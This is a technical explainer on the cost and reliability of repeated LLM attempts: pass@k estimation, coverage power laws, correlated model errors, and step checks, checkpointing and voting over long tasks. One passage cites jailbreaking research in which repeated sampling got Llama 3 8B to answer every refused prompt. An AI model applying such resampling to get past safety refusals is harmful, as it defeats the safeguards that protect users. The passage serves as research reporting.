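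These figures assume that every attempt takes the same time and that every task has the same success rate. In practice, the script can cancel the rest of a batch as soon as one attempt passes, which reduces both the wait and the bill. On a task that the cheap model can't solve, a batch of ten costs 60 cents, whereas under the sequential rule the script would have escalated after four attempts, at 24 cents. But the batch takes only two minutes to fail, while the four sequential attempts take eight.

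The right balance depends on the cost of delay. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns a dollar price to each minute of delay and to each wrong answer. On difficult mathematics questions, slower reasoning models were generally the better choice once a wrong answer cost more than $10, with delay priced at up to $5 a minute. When delay cost $10 a minute, that threshold rose to $100.

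## How much do extra attempts help, and where do they stop helping?

The first few attempts usually help most, because the easy tasks pass early. Each further gain in the share of tasks solved takes more attempts than the last. On tasks the model can't solve, retrying only adds cost.

### Estimating coverage

The simplest way to estimate coverage at k attempts is to make k attempts at each task and count the tasks with at least one success. With more than k attempts per task, the pass@k formula of Chen and colleagues gives a steadier estimate by averaging over every group of k attempts. The formula is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the experiment.

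Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, and a researcher makes ten attempts to estimate pass@10. The true value is 65%, but this shortcut averages only 49%. About 35% of such experiments have no successes, and both the shortcut and the unbiased formula then give zero. The unbiased formula still averages 65% because it gives 100% in all the other experiments. The shortcut gives only 65% when there is exactly one success.

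Neither method can show how further attempts would go on a task with no successes so far, and the unbiased formula can't estimate coverage for more attempts than the researcher made. More attempts are also a poor substitute for more tasks for measuring a model's average accuracy. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed logs with 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem. Because problems differ so much in difficulty, 10,000 attempts at one problem gave about as much information about average accuracy as two independent observations.

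### Large Language Monkeys

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of repeated attempts. It covered five sets of tasks: school word problems, harder competition mathematics, formal proofs in Lean, programming contests (CodeContests), and real software issues from GitHub (SWE-bench Lite). For the first four, two Llama 3 models made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. For SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each issue.

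Coverage rose on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, an average of about 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%. That comparison favours DeepSeek, which had 250 attempts per issue and the benchmark's own tests to identify any that succeeded.

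Weaker models had some of the steepest gains. Gemma-2B's coverage of the programming contests, meaning the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. The coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on competition mathematics.

In most cases, coverage c after k attempts roughly followed

log c ≈ a·k^b

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Both are negative when coverage is rising towards 100%. This is a power law in the logarithm of coverage, and over much of its range it looks like steady growth for every tenfold increase in attempts. The fit was poor in some cases, most noticeably on the Lean proofs.

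When Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the logarithm of the number of attempts, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, shifted sideways. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts that a stronger model in its family needed to reach the same coverage. If that multiple is smaller than the stronger model's price per attempt divided by the weaker model's, the weaker model costs less.

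The paper's price comparison gave every model the same software for navigating and editing code:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.62% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.00% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.70% | $51 |

Five attempts by the cheap model solved more issues than one attempt by either expensive model, at less than a third of the cost. Running the attempts one at a time and stopping at the first one that passed would have cost even less.

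When Brown and colleagues held total computation fixed, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters had higher coverage than the one with 70 billion on both sets of mathematics problems and on the Lean proofs. But on the programming contests, the larger model was almost always better.

The same pattern holds for current models. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven AI agents 250 software projects that contained security flaws. The agents had to find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they were. An attempt by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost 4 cents and succeeded 57.6% of the time, and within four attempts it repaired 73.6% of the projects. An attempt by Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, cost $1.85 and succeeded 67.1% of the time. Four DeepSeek attempts therefore repaired more projects than one Opus attempt, for about a twelfth of the price. Four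 Opus attempts repaired 79.2%, at $7.40 per project.

These figures overstate what a retry loop could do in ordinary security work. The benchmark's verifier runs attacks written for the specific flaws. Someone looking for unknown flaws doesn't have those attacks, so they can't use a script to choose which of four patches to keep.

### Why the gains shrink

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. At p = 0.2, each extra attempt cuts that chance by a fifth. But average coverage across a benchmark rises much more slowly.

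Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They used the earlier study's data on mathematics problems and a second study's data on jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests that its safety training should make it refuse. On each problem or prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially, as expected. The average followed a power law because the success rates had a heavy tail near zero, meaning that a small share of the problems had extremely low success rates. These problems made up most of the remaining failures.

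After k attempts, the unsolved tasks are mostly those with a success rate per attempt below about 1/k. How fast coverage grows therefore depends on how many tasks have success rates that low. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero, then the share of unsolved tasks eventually falls in proportion to k^(−b). They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

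The Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution from the previous section has b = 0.2 and an average success rate of 20%. The share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is exactly

(0.8/1) × (1.8/2) × (2.8/3) × … × ((k − 0.2)/k)

Each factor is the chance that the next attempt fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. The table compares the resulting coverage with the coverage for a set of tasks that all have p = 0.2.

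| Attempts | Coverage if every task has p = 0.2 | Coverage under Beta(0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 39% |
| 10 | 89% | 46% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 66% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 78% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 86% |

Ten attempts per task give 89% coverage if the tasks are equally hard, and 46% if their success rates follow the Beta distribution. Reaching 89% in the second case would take about 33,000 attempts per task. When the number of attempts per task, k, is large, the share of tasks left unsolved is about 0.86 × k^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many attempts.

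Bay and Yearick prove that this shortfall occurs whenever success rates vary between tasks. Coverage after two or more attempts is then always below the result of putting the average rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. On CWE-bench, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's average success rate of 57.6% would imply 97% coverage after four attempts, but actual coverage was 73.6%. The model passed all four attempts on 92 projects and none on 66, so retries helped only on the other 92, where it passed only some attempts.

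Real success rates seem to have this kind of tail, though not these exact numbers. Schaeffer and colleagues got good fits from relatives of the Beta distribution, with an extra parameter for the highest success rate, since many of the models they studied never exceeded 1% or 10% on any problem. Llama 3 8B didn't fit the pattern. Jailbreaking succeeded on every prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so the model had no heavy tail, and its curve rose faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the tail may arise partly because people choose benchmark problems with a spread of difficulty, so a company's own queue of bugs could have a different tail.

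A fitted distribution can also predict coverage at untested budgets. In tests on artificial data, this method's error in estimating the exponent b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the coverage curve. A team could use the method to decide whether another thousand attempts would be worth the money, but its prediction depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, where there is the least data.

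### Blind spots

If a model has no chance at all on some tasks, coverage can never reach 100%. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, divide the failures after k attempts into two parts:

share unsolved after k attempts = B + R(k)

B is the share of tasks on which the model's chance of success is exactly zero. R(k) is the share that the model could solve but hasn't solved after k attempts. As k grows, R(k) shrinks toward zero, so coverage approaches 1 − B.

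A finite experiment gives only an upper limit on B, because some of the failures may be bad luck. GPT-5.4 nano solved 79.0% of software tasks with eight attempts and 79.2% with sixteen. Even a curve this flat doesn't show whether the remaining tasks are impossible for the model or have success rates of, say, one in a thousand.

If a model fails a task n times in a row, its success rate on that task is below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. After ten thousand failures, the limit is 0.03%. If each attempt and its check cost six cents, as in the previous section's example, a task at that limit would cost $200 per success on average. For most purposes, such a task is beyond the model's reach, even if its true chance of success isn't zero. The 3/n rule is too rough for very small n. An exact calculation shows that four failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 53%, so DeepSeek may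 be able to complete many of the 66 projects it failed four times.

Whether extra attempts help depends on both the model and the task. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models on the programming contests, and none solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts, although one of them reached 57% on competition mathematics. The team suspects the models had seen too little code in training.

Sometimes a task fails because the check is wrong. Of 128 school word problems, Llama 3 70B failed only one on all 10,000 attempts, and the answer key for that problem turned out to be wrong. It is therefore worth having a person check any task that fails far more often than similar ones before the script escalates it.

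Reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic verifier can move a model's first-attempt success and its coverage at 256 attempts in opposite directions, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports coverage at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts. This could happen if training makes a model use its most common method more often and drop rarer methods that occasionally solved a hard problem. The best model for a single attempt may therefore not be the best one for repeated attempts. On CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by 6.6 points on one attempt, but DeepSeek was slightly ahead after four, at 73.6% to 72.8%.

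### Why adding another model helps less than expected

A second model can solve some of the problems the first one fails, but usually fewer than its overall success rate suggests. The three leading agents on CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon, each solved between 77% and 79% of the 250 projects within four attempts. If their failures had been independent, all three would have failed on only about 1% of the projects, or about 3. Together they solved 226 and missed 24.

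The two models tend to fail on the same projects, which makes escalating from one to the other less effective. GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of the 52 projects (33%) on which Opus failed all four attempts, compared with 73% of all projects. Opus solved 33 of the 68 projects (49%) that Astra had missed, compared with 79% of all projects.

Adding models still helped. The best single agent solved 198 projects with four attempts at each, and the three agents together solved 226. But the three had twelve attempts between them, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues didn't test Opus alone with twelve, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from variety and how much from extra attempts. None of the eleven agents solved the hardest twenty projects, despite 44 attempts at each between them.

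Models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or an architecture, and also among more accurate models. Choosing several strong models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independent errors.

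This finding matters most when there is no reliable verifier. Two models that agree on a wrong answer can outvote a third that is right, and an AI judge may accept a mistake it would have made. A sound test suite rejects wrong answers whether or not they match. With such a test suite, the important figure is the share of tasks on which every model fails.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine the share of tasks that all three models fail. Suppose models A and B each fail half of the tasks, independently. If model C fails exactly when A and B have the same result, all three fail together on a quarter of the tasks. If C instead fails exactly when A and B have different results, all three never fail together. In both cases, C fails half the time and every pair looks independent. The only safe way to find out what a third model adds is to run it on the tasks that the first two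 failed.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Best-of-k results can make very different models look alike. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models five times each on 467 tasks that involve calling web services. A typical task starts with a failed request, caused for example by an expired login token. The model has to fix the problem, finish the job and report the right result.

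| Measure | Lowest model | Highest model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one success in five | 85.4% | 92.3% | 7 points |
| Average single attempt | 68.5% | 89.0% | 20.5 points |
| Success on all five | 42.2% | 86.1% | 44 points |

Wan and colleagues estimate that 19 equally reliable models would have differed by about seven points on the all-five measure by chance, so chance alone does not explain the 44-point gap. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest best-of-five score and cost less than a cent per run on the longest tasks, compared with 17 cents for GPT-5.5.

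The gaps differ because a best-of-five score ignores a model's failures on any task it solves at least once. A model that succeeds on 70% of attempts at a task has a 99.8% chance of at least one success in five, and a model that succeeds on 95% is almost certain of one. Their chances of succeeding all five times are 17% and 77%. Best-of-five scores are also close together because no model solved 18 of the tasks in 95 attempts, which by itself limits any model's score to about 96%. In those tasks the grader checked steps that the instructions didn't mention, although a reference solution did pass.

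For a given average success rate, uneven difficulty across tasks lowers the chance of at least one success in several attempts but raises the chance that every attempt succeeds. GPT-5.4 mini succeeded on 68.5% of attempts on average. If that had been its success rate on every task, it would have passed all five attempts only 15% of the time. It actually did so 42.2% of the time, because it solves some tasks almost always and others rarely. That is still 26 points below its single-attempt rate, compared with a gap of 1.8 to 3.8 points for the strongest models. A cheap model can therefore be good at finding a solution within a few attempts but a poor choice for work that has to succeed every time.

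### Which measure to use

When a task has a reliable verifier and failed attempts can be thrown away, the right measures are coverage at the number of attempts the budget allows and cost per verified success. The leap-day bug is such a task because a bad patch changes only a temporary copy of the code. Pass@1 would undervalue a cheap model here, while pass@10,000 would overvalue it unless someone intends to pay for that many attempts.

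Without a verifier, coverage is only an upper limit on accuracy. When Brown and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on competition mathematics, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. They also selected answers by majority vote and with a second model that scored them. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

More attempts only make the model's most common answer clearer, so voting eventually stops helping. Bay and Yearick show that its accuracy levels off at the share of problems for which the most common answer is correct. On the other problems, extra votes make a correct result less likely. In data from a model with one billion parameters, voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, while coverage reached 88% at 256. Voting did work on many problems that the model got right less than half the time, because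 its wrong answers were scattered and the right one was still the most common. Comparisons on unverified tasks should therefore use the accuracy of the submitted answer, which is pass@1 for a single attempt or the measured accuracy after voting or other selection.

Some tasks have a verifier, but a failed attempt can still do harm. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, a check can detect the error, but another attempt won't reverse the payment. Wan and colleagues recommend the all-five measure for agents whose actions have outside effects like this. If the agent can first rehearse the job on a copy of the system, failed attempts do no harm and coverage is the right measure again.

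## What changes when a task has many dependent steps?

In a long task, each step builds on earlier ones, so one unnoticed error can ruin everything after it. If the work is checked only at the end, a cheap model's higher error rate adds more and more to the cost as the task gets longer. A cheap, reliable check after every step keeps that added cost small at any length.

Suppose the shop with the leap-day bug decides to replace the date-handling code throughout its software. The job takes 200 edits, and each edit depends on the ones before it. A script can request all 200 edits from a model and test the result once at the end, or it can test each edit before requesting the next.

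### How errors compound

If each step goes wrong with probability e, errors are independent, and no later step repairs one, a run of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − e)^n

A model that errs on 2% of steps completes 10 steps without an error 82% of the time, 100 steps 13% of the time and 200 steps 1.8% of the time. A model that errs on 0.1% of steps completes 200 steps without an error 82% of the time.

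*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this kind of explanation on repetitive tasks, including the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The prompt gave the models a simple algorithm for finding each move, and random labels on the disks ruled out memorized solutions. The models became less accurate as they had to list more moves, and the decline was consistent with a build-up of small random errors. The models didn't have to work out a strategy, so a failure of reasoning is a less likely explanation.

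Office work fits the formula less well. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax, notes that one wrong classification can bias later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemptions. The success rate for the whole task can then be higher or lower than the formula predicts. It is higher when errors cluster in hard cases. If a model makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs on 4% of steps in the other half, its average error rate is 2%. It completes 51% of 100-step tasks, while the formula predicts 13%.

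### Checking at the end or at every step

With only a final check, the script runs all n steps, tests the result and starts again if it fails. If each step costs 1 and the final check is cheap enough to ignore, the expected cost is

n / (1 − e)^n

If the script instead checks each step and repeats it until it passes, the expected cost is

n(1 + c_v) / (1 − e)

where c_v is the price of a check, measured in steps. The cost with a final check grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the cost with step checks grows only in proportion to it.

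Suppose a cheap model gets 2% of steps wrong and costs 1 unit per step, while an expensive model gets 0.1% wrong and costs 20 units per step. The table shows the expected cost of each method when checks are free and never wrong.

| Steps | Cheap model, final check | Expensive model, final check | Cheap model, every step checked | Expensive model, every step checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 202 | 10 | 200 |
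| 100 | 754 | 2,210 | 102 | 2,002 |
| 200 | 11,371 | 4,886 | 204 | 4,004 |
| 500 | 12.2 million | 16,491 | 510 | 10,010 |

With only a final check, the two models cost the same at about 156 steps. At that length, the cheap model succeeds a twentieth as often as the expensive one, which cancels its lower price. On longer tasks, the expensive model costs less. At 500 steps, about one in 24,000 of the cheap model's runs succeeds.

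When each step can be checked at almost no cost, the cheap model costs less than the expensive one, however many steps the task has. Repeating failed steps adds only 2% to the cheap model's cost, so the expensive model's greater accuracy would save very little.

Step checks also limit the damage from edits the cheap model can't make. If 1% of edits are like this, a 200-edit job contains two of them on average. Only 13% of such jobs contain none, so most jobs would fail however often the script reran them in full. Step checks let the script send only the failed edits to the expensive model. If it makes four cheap attempts at each impossible edit first, the job costs about 250 on average, compared with 4,004 for using the expensive model throughout. This assumes the expensive model can make the edits the cheap one can't.

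### How often to check

Some checks are too slow to run after every step. The shop's full test suite, for example, might take longer than the model takes to make several edits. The script can instead check after every k steps and return to the last checkpoint if the check fails. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out the best interval between checks by adapting a rule for how often a long computation should save its progress in case of a crash.

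A segment of k steps and its check cost k + c_v, and the segment passes with probability (1 − e)^k. The task has n/k segments, so the expected total cost is

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c_v)(1 − e)^(−k)

Setting k to 1 gives the formula for checking every step, and setting it to n gives the formula for a final check, with the price of that check included. A short interval wastes money on checks, and a long one wastes money on repeated work. The cost is lowest at

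k* = ½(√(c_v² + 4c_v/β) − c_v)

where β = −ln(1 − e), which is close to e when errors are rare. If checks are cheap and errors are rare, k* is roughly √(c_v/e).

For the cheap model, e is 0.02 and β is 0.0202. If a check costs as much as five steps, then c_v = 5 and the best segment length is (√(c_v² + 4c_v/β) − c_v)/2 = (√1,015 − 5)/2 ≈ 13.4, so the script should check about every 13 edits. Thirteen edits and a check cost as much as 18 steps. They pass 77% of the time, so each finished segment costs 23.4 steps on average, or 1.80 per edit.

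The exact interval matters little unless it is very short or very long. Checking every 10 edits costs 1.84 per edit and checking every 20 costs 1.87, but checking after every edit costs 6.12 and checking every 100 costs 7.92.

With the same check, the expensive model's best interval is 16 edits, and it costs 20.6 per edit, more than eleven times as much as the cheap model. On a very long task, with each model using its own best interval, the expensive model becomes the better choice only if a check costs at least as much as about 440 cheap steps.

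The law assumes that a check costs the same however many steps it covers. That is roughly true of a test suite, but an AI judge that reads every edit costs more for a longer segment. Zhao and colleagues show that if the price of a check is proportional to the number of steps it covers, the script should check every step, because waiting saves nothing on checks and adds repeated work.

### Step checks that make mistakes

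Errors can still compound when checks are imperfect, though more slowly. Suppose a check accepts a wrong step with probability p_a and rejects a right one with probability p_r. Zhao and colleagues give the probability that an accepted step is wrong as

q = e·p_a / (e·p_a + (1 − e)(1 − p_r))

If each accepted step has probability q of being wrong, a run of n steps is entirely correct with probability (1 − q)^n. If the cheap model's check accepts 5% of wrong steps and rejects 2% of right ones, q is about 0.1%. The check makes the cheap model about as reliable per step as the unchecked expensive model, but it still completes 1,000 steps without an error only 35% of the time.

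If two independent checks had to accept each step, that figure would rise to 95%. But running the same test twice gives the same verdict, and an AI judge that misses a mistake once will often miss it again. Zhao and colleagues found in their experiments that the verifier's error rate depended on the answer it was checking. Extra checks also reject more correct work, so the model has to make more attempts.

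An imperfect check that uses little compute can work well on each step when combined with an occasional strict check. Zhao and colleagues give an example with 1,020 steps and a 5% error rate. The step check uses a fifth as much compute as a step, accepts 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. A perfect check of a whole segment uses as much compute as two steps. Running only the perfect check, every five steps, uses 1.81 steps' worth of compute per finished step. Running the step check twice on every step, with no perfect check, uses 1.63 and leaves up to a 5% chance of an error somewhere in the result. Running the step check once on every step and the perfect check every 51 steps uses 1.41 and leaves no errors.

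### Tests with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations. Each calculation multiplied the previous result by one number, added another and kept the last 16 digits. On separate chains, they had measured an error rate of 4.9% per step and found that a yes-or-no check by the model cost 0.874 times as much as a step. They predicted that 44.8% of unchecked chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did.

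They then used an ordinary program as a perfect check and assumed that each check was equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 steps. They correctly predicted that the best intervals between checks, among those they tried, would be 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively. In a final comparison on 100 new chains per method, they counted each check by the program as 0.874 steps and allowed a failure rate of up to 10%. Their rule chose a check every four steps. It failed on one chain in 100 and had the lowest average total of any method that met the target, at 25.2 steps including checks, exactly as predicted.

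These results support the cost formula, but the task suited it unusually well. The checking program could calculate the right answer itself, so the task didn't need a language model. The formula also assumes a constant error rate, but the measured rate varied sharply between points in the chain. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the error rate stays between two known limits, the expected cost lies between the costs the formula gives for those limits.

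Another of their experiments shows that the number of steps depends on how much the model does in each call. They linked school and competition mathematics problems into chains of 16, with each answer feeding into the next problem. When GPT-6 Astra answered a whole chain in one call, it got 65 of 70 final answers right and used 1,311 input tokens per chain. A strong model can therefore turn 16 steps into one and still succeed most of the time. When the model solved one problem at a time and checked each answer, it got all 70 right and used 3,217 input tokens per chain. A third version, which sent the whole history again with every problem, got 67 right and used 35,124 input tokens, nearly eleven times as many as the second.

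### A million steps by voting

MAKER, a system from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, used a cheap model to complete more than a million dependent steps without an error (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). The system had the model answer each step several times and chose an answer by vote, without using a verifier.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models had usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks. MAKER used a separate call to OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a cheap model without extended reasoning, for every vote on every move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and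 the position after it, which went into the prompt for the following move. Because no call included the earlier history, prompts stayed short.

For each move, MAKER kept collecting answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues call this *first-to-ahead-by-k voting*. In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. If the required lead is d votes, the right answer then wins with probability

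1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^d)

This probability is close to 1 when the error rate e is small. At an error rate of one in a thousand, roughly what the model achieved when its answers were short, a million-step run without voting would almost certainly fail. Requiring a two-vote lead before accepting each move raises the chance of getting every move right to 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%.

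MAKER also discarded any answer that was malformed or longer than 750 tokens. Preliminary tests had suggested that badly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning, so repairing the format could let a wrong move into the vote. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such repeated errors are the main danger for voting because they can give a wrong answer the lead.

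The system made every move correctly. Most of the cost came from the first three votes on each move, although one move took 18 rounds.

If c is the cost of one answer, n the number of moves and v the share of answers that MAKER keeps, the expected cost is approximately

c·n·d / (v(1 − 2e))

The required vote lead, d, grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, n. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a 95% chance of a perfect run requires a lead of two votes for a thousand moves, three for a million and four for a billion. The total cost therefore grows in proportion to n log n. It would grow much faster if each call had to produce many moves, because two long answers rarely match exactly.

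The formula also explains why the model with the cheapest tokens wasn't the cheapest overall. Meyerson and colleagues estimated each model's error rate on a sample of moves before the full run. Among the closed models they compared, gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest token price and o3-mini had the lowest error rate, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost. A high error rate raises the cost because the vote needs a larger lead and also takes more answers to build any given lead. Suppose model A errs on one move in a thousand, and model B costs a quarter as much per answer but errs on 30% of moves. For a million moves, A would need a lead of three votes and about three answers per move, while B would need a lead of 20 and about 50 answers, so B would cost about four times as much overall. The open model gpt-oss-20b had an even lower expected cost than gpt-4.1-mini, but the team found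 OpenAI's service more reliable for millions of calls.

### Why voting is weaker than a verifier

Voting identifies the answer a model gives most often, without checking it against an outside standard as a verifier does. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes MAKER's voting, which it calls "stochastic redundancy" (repeated random sampling), from a deterministic check.

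For the Towers of Hanoi, a short program could have checked every move against the strategy, which would have cut the answers needed per move from three to about 1.001. A check can also save more as the number of steps, n, increases. Zhao and colleagues prove that, on some tasks, any method that only resamples the current step needs a number of calls that grows in proportion to n log n, while with a perfect step check it grows in proportion to n.

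As with whole tasks, voting fails when the most common answer is wrong, whereas a perfect check can still find the right one. *LEAD* (2026) found this problem in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two groups of checkers swap sides. o4-mini answered each step 32 times and the majority answer was used, but accuracy still fell on larger puzzles. The main difficulty was working out the position after a move, not choosing the move, and the model made this mistake too consistently for voting to correct it.

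### What MAKER leaves open

The strongest reason for caution about MAKER is that people had already done much of the work. The prompt included a strategy that solves the puzzle for any even number of disks, and Meyerson and colleagues had divided the task into single moves. An ordinary program using that strategy could also produce all the moves at almost no cost.

Meyerson and colleagues reply that they wanted to separate execution (following a plan without a mistake) from insight (finding the plan). They chose the strategy that models most often suggest when the prompt doesn't include one. They also say they used the puzzle to test whether a system of model calls can stay accurate over a very long task, not to produce the moves. In a preliminary experiment, they had models split multiplications of large numbers into smaller problems and vote on how to split them, with results they call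 promising. They leave open whether some important tasks can't be split this way, or would take too much computation to split.

This is a good defence of MAKER as a test of execution, but it doesn't show that cheap models can take over long tasks in general. The reported costs exclude finding the plan. The team could also measure error rates easily because it knew the right answer for every move, and people rarely have such answers in office work.

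### Checking selected steps in coding and office work

Coding agents seldom have an exact check for each step, because an action such as opening a file or running a command isn't right or wrong in itself. A step verifier therefore has to predict whether the action will help. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with about 4 billion parameters to make this prediction. It scores each action the coding agent proposes. If the score is low, the agent suggests alternatives and the small model picks the best.

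The test used the 500 software tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, with MiniMax-M2.7 as the coding agent. Runs averaged about 46 steps. The costs below are relative to a run without checks.

| Method | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.47% | 1.00 |
| Trained verifier, 3.43% of steps | 77.20% | 1.09 |
| Untrained 4B verifier, every step | 76.40% | 2.26 |
| MiniMax checks its own steps, every step | 75.27% | 3.35 |
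| Three full runs, MiniMax picks one | 75.85% | 3.50 |
| Three full runs, perfect choice | 82.20% | 3.00 |

Checking a few steps was much cheaper than checking all of them and solved slightly more tasks. The cost per solved task still rose by about 7%. The gain of 1.73 percentage points is only slightly larger than the 1.40-point spread reported between repeated runs without checks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent, the same verifier raised the success rate from 72.60% to 74.27% and the cost by 13%. Both cost figures exclude running the small verifier, so the real costs are somewhat higher.

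The bottom row shows the benefit of a reliable final check. A loop that ran each task up to three times, stopping at the first correct result, would also reach 82.20%. If failed runs cost the same as successful ones, the loop would cost less than 1.5 times as much as a single run, because three quarters of the tasks would pass the first time. Selective step checks are therefore most useful when there is no good test of the finished work.

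Checking more steps can also reduce the number of tasks solved. On a subset of 202 tasks, one version of the trained verifier solved 72.28% when it examined fewer than 1% of steps and 67.16% when it examined all of them. Zou and colleagues suggest that the alternatives at a typical step differ too little for the verifier to rank them well. They also calculate that, at their example prices and with a free verifier, the agent's runs would have to be 3% shorter for checking to pay for itself if the verifier examined 5% of steps, and 42% shorter if it examined all of them. The largest reduction in run length they measured was 19%.

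Step checks can save more when their results determine which model does the work. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a small model operates a computer by default. One monitor detects when the small model is stuck, for example if it keeps clicking the same button. Another detects when the small model seems to have completed a milestone, and a larger model then checks whether the work still matches the user's request. The larger model takes over if the small model is stuck or the check fails.

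On OSWorld's desktop tasks, the small EvoCUA-8B solved 43.3% of tasks at an estimated 2.2 cents per attempted task, and the larger Kimi K2.5 solved 60.1% at 13.2 cents. Together they solved 58.2% at 5.1 cents. This works out to about 9 cents per solved task for the pair and 22 cents for Kimi alone. EvoCUA alone was cheaper, at about 5 cents per solved task, but left more than half of the tasks unsolved. When the pair's progress was checked at fixed intervals instead of at milestones and signs of trouble, they solved 55.1% at 7 cents. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the savings were proportionally smaller. AgentTrek-32B and GPT-5.2 together solved 58.8% at 20.8 cents, and GPT-5.2 alone solved 60.1% at 33.5 cents.

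Spreadsheets allow a more objective check. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) describes Leni, an office agent that recalculates a finished workbook with a separate program. A small model then compares the results with the task, and a large model repairs any error it finds. Across 397 spreadsheet tasks, this loop caught 8 of 40 errors and repaired 6, with no false alarms, raising the success rate from 89.75% to 91.25%. Dastidar's company sells Leni, so this is a vendor's evaluation, though a fairly modest one. In a single trial where the large model checked its own workbooks, it fixed only 2 tasks, compared with 6 for the loop.

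Dastidar also gives a formula for the effect of such a loop on a long task. If a step is right with probability p, the loop catches a share c of errors, repairs a share r of those it catches and never damages correct work, the new success rate per step is

p + (1 − p)·c·r

If every step had a 95% success rate, catching and repairing errors at Leni's measured rates would raise it to 95.75%. A ten-step task would then succeed 65% of the time instead of 60%, so with a low catch rate, errors still compound almost as much. Dastidar's data don't test this prediction because they cover whole spreadsheet tasks.

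### What a task must offer

To check a step, the verifier needs a state it can inspect. Code is easy to check because its files show every edit and the tests can run at any point. Work in a web browser is harder to check, since a screenshot of a form may not show whether the website saved it. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that investigates what a computer-using agent has done. It makes tens of tool and model calls for each run, about ten times as many as an AI judge that gives its verdict in one call. When it has only a recording, it gives no verdict on requirements the recording has no evidence for, and more calls can't supply that evidence.

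The script must also be able to undo a failed step. In the date-handling job, it can restore the files from the last checkpoint. If a step can't be undone, such as sending an email to a customer, the script has to check it before carrying it out. Sometimes a model can repair a mistake without undoing the step. In the system by Wei and colleagues, the larger model continues from the current screen, which works if the small model hasn't done anything permanent.

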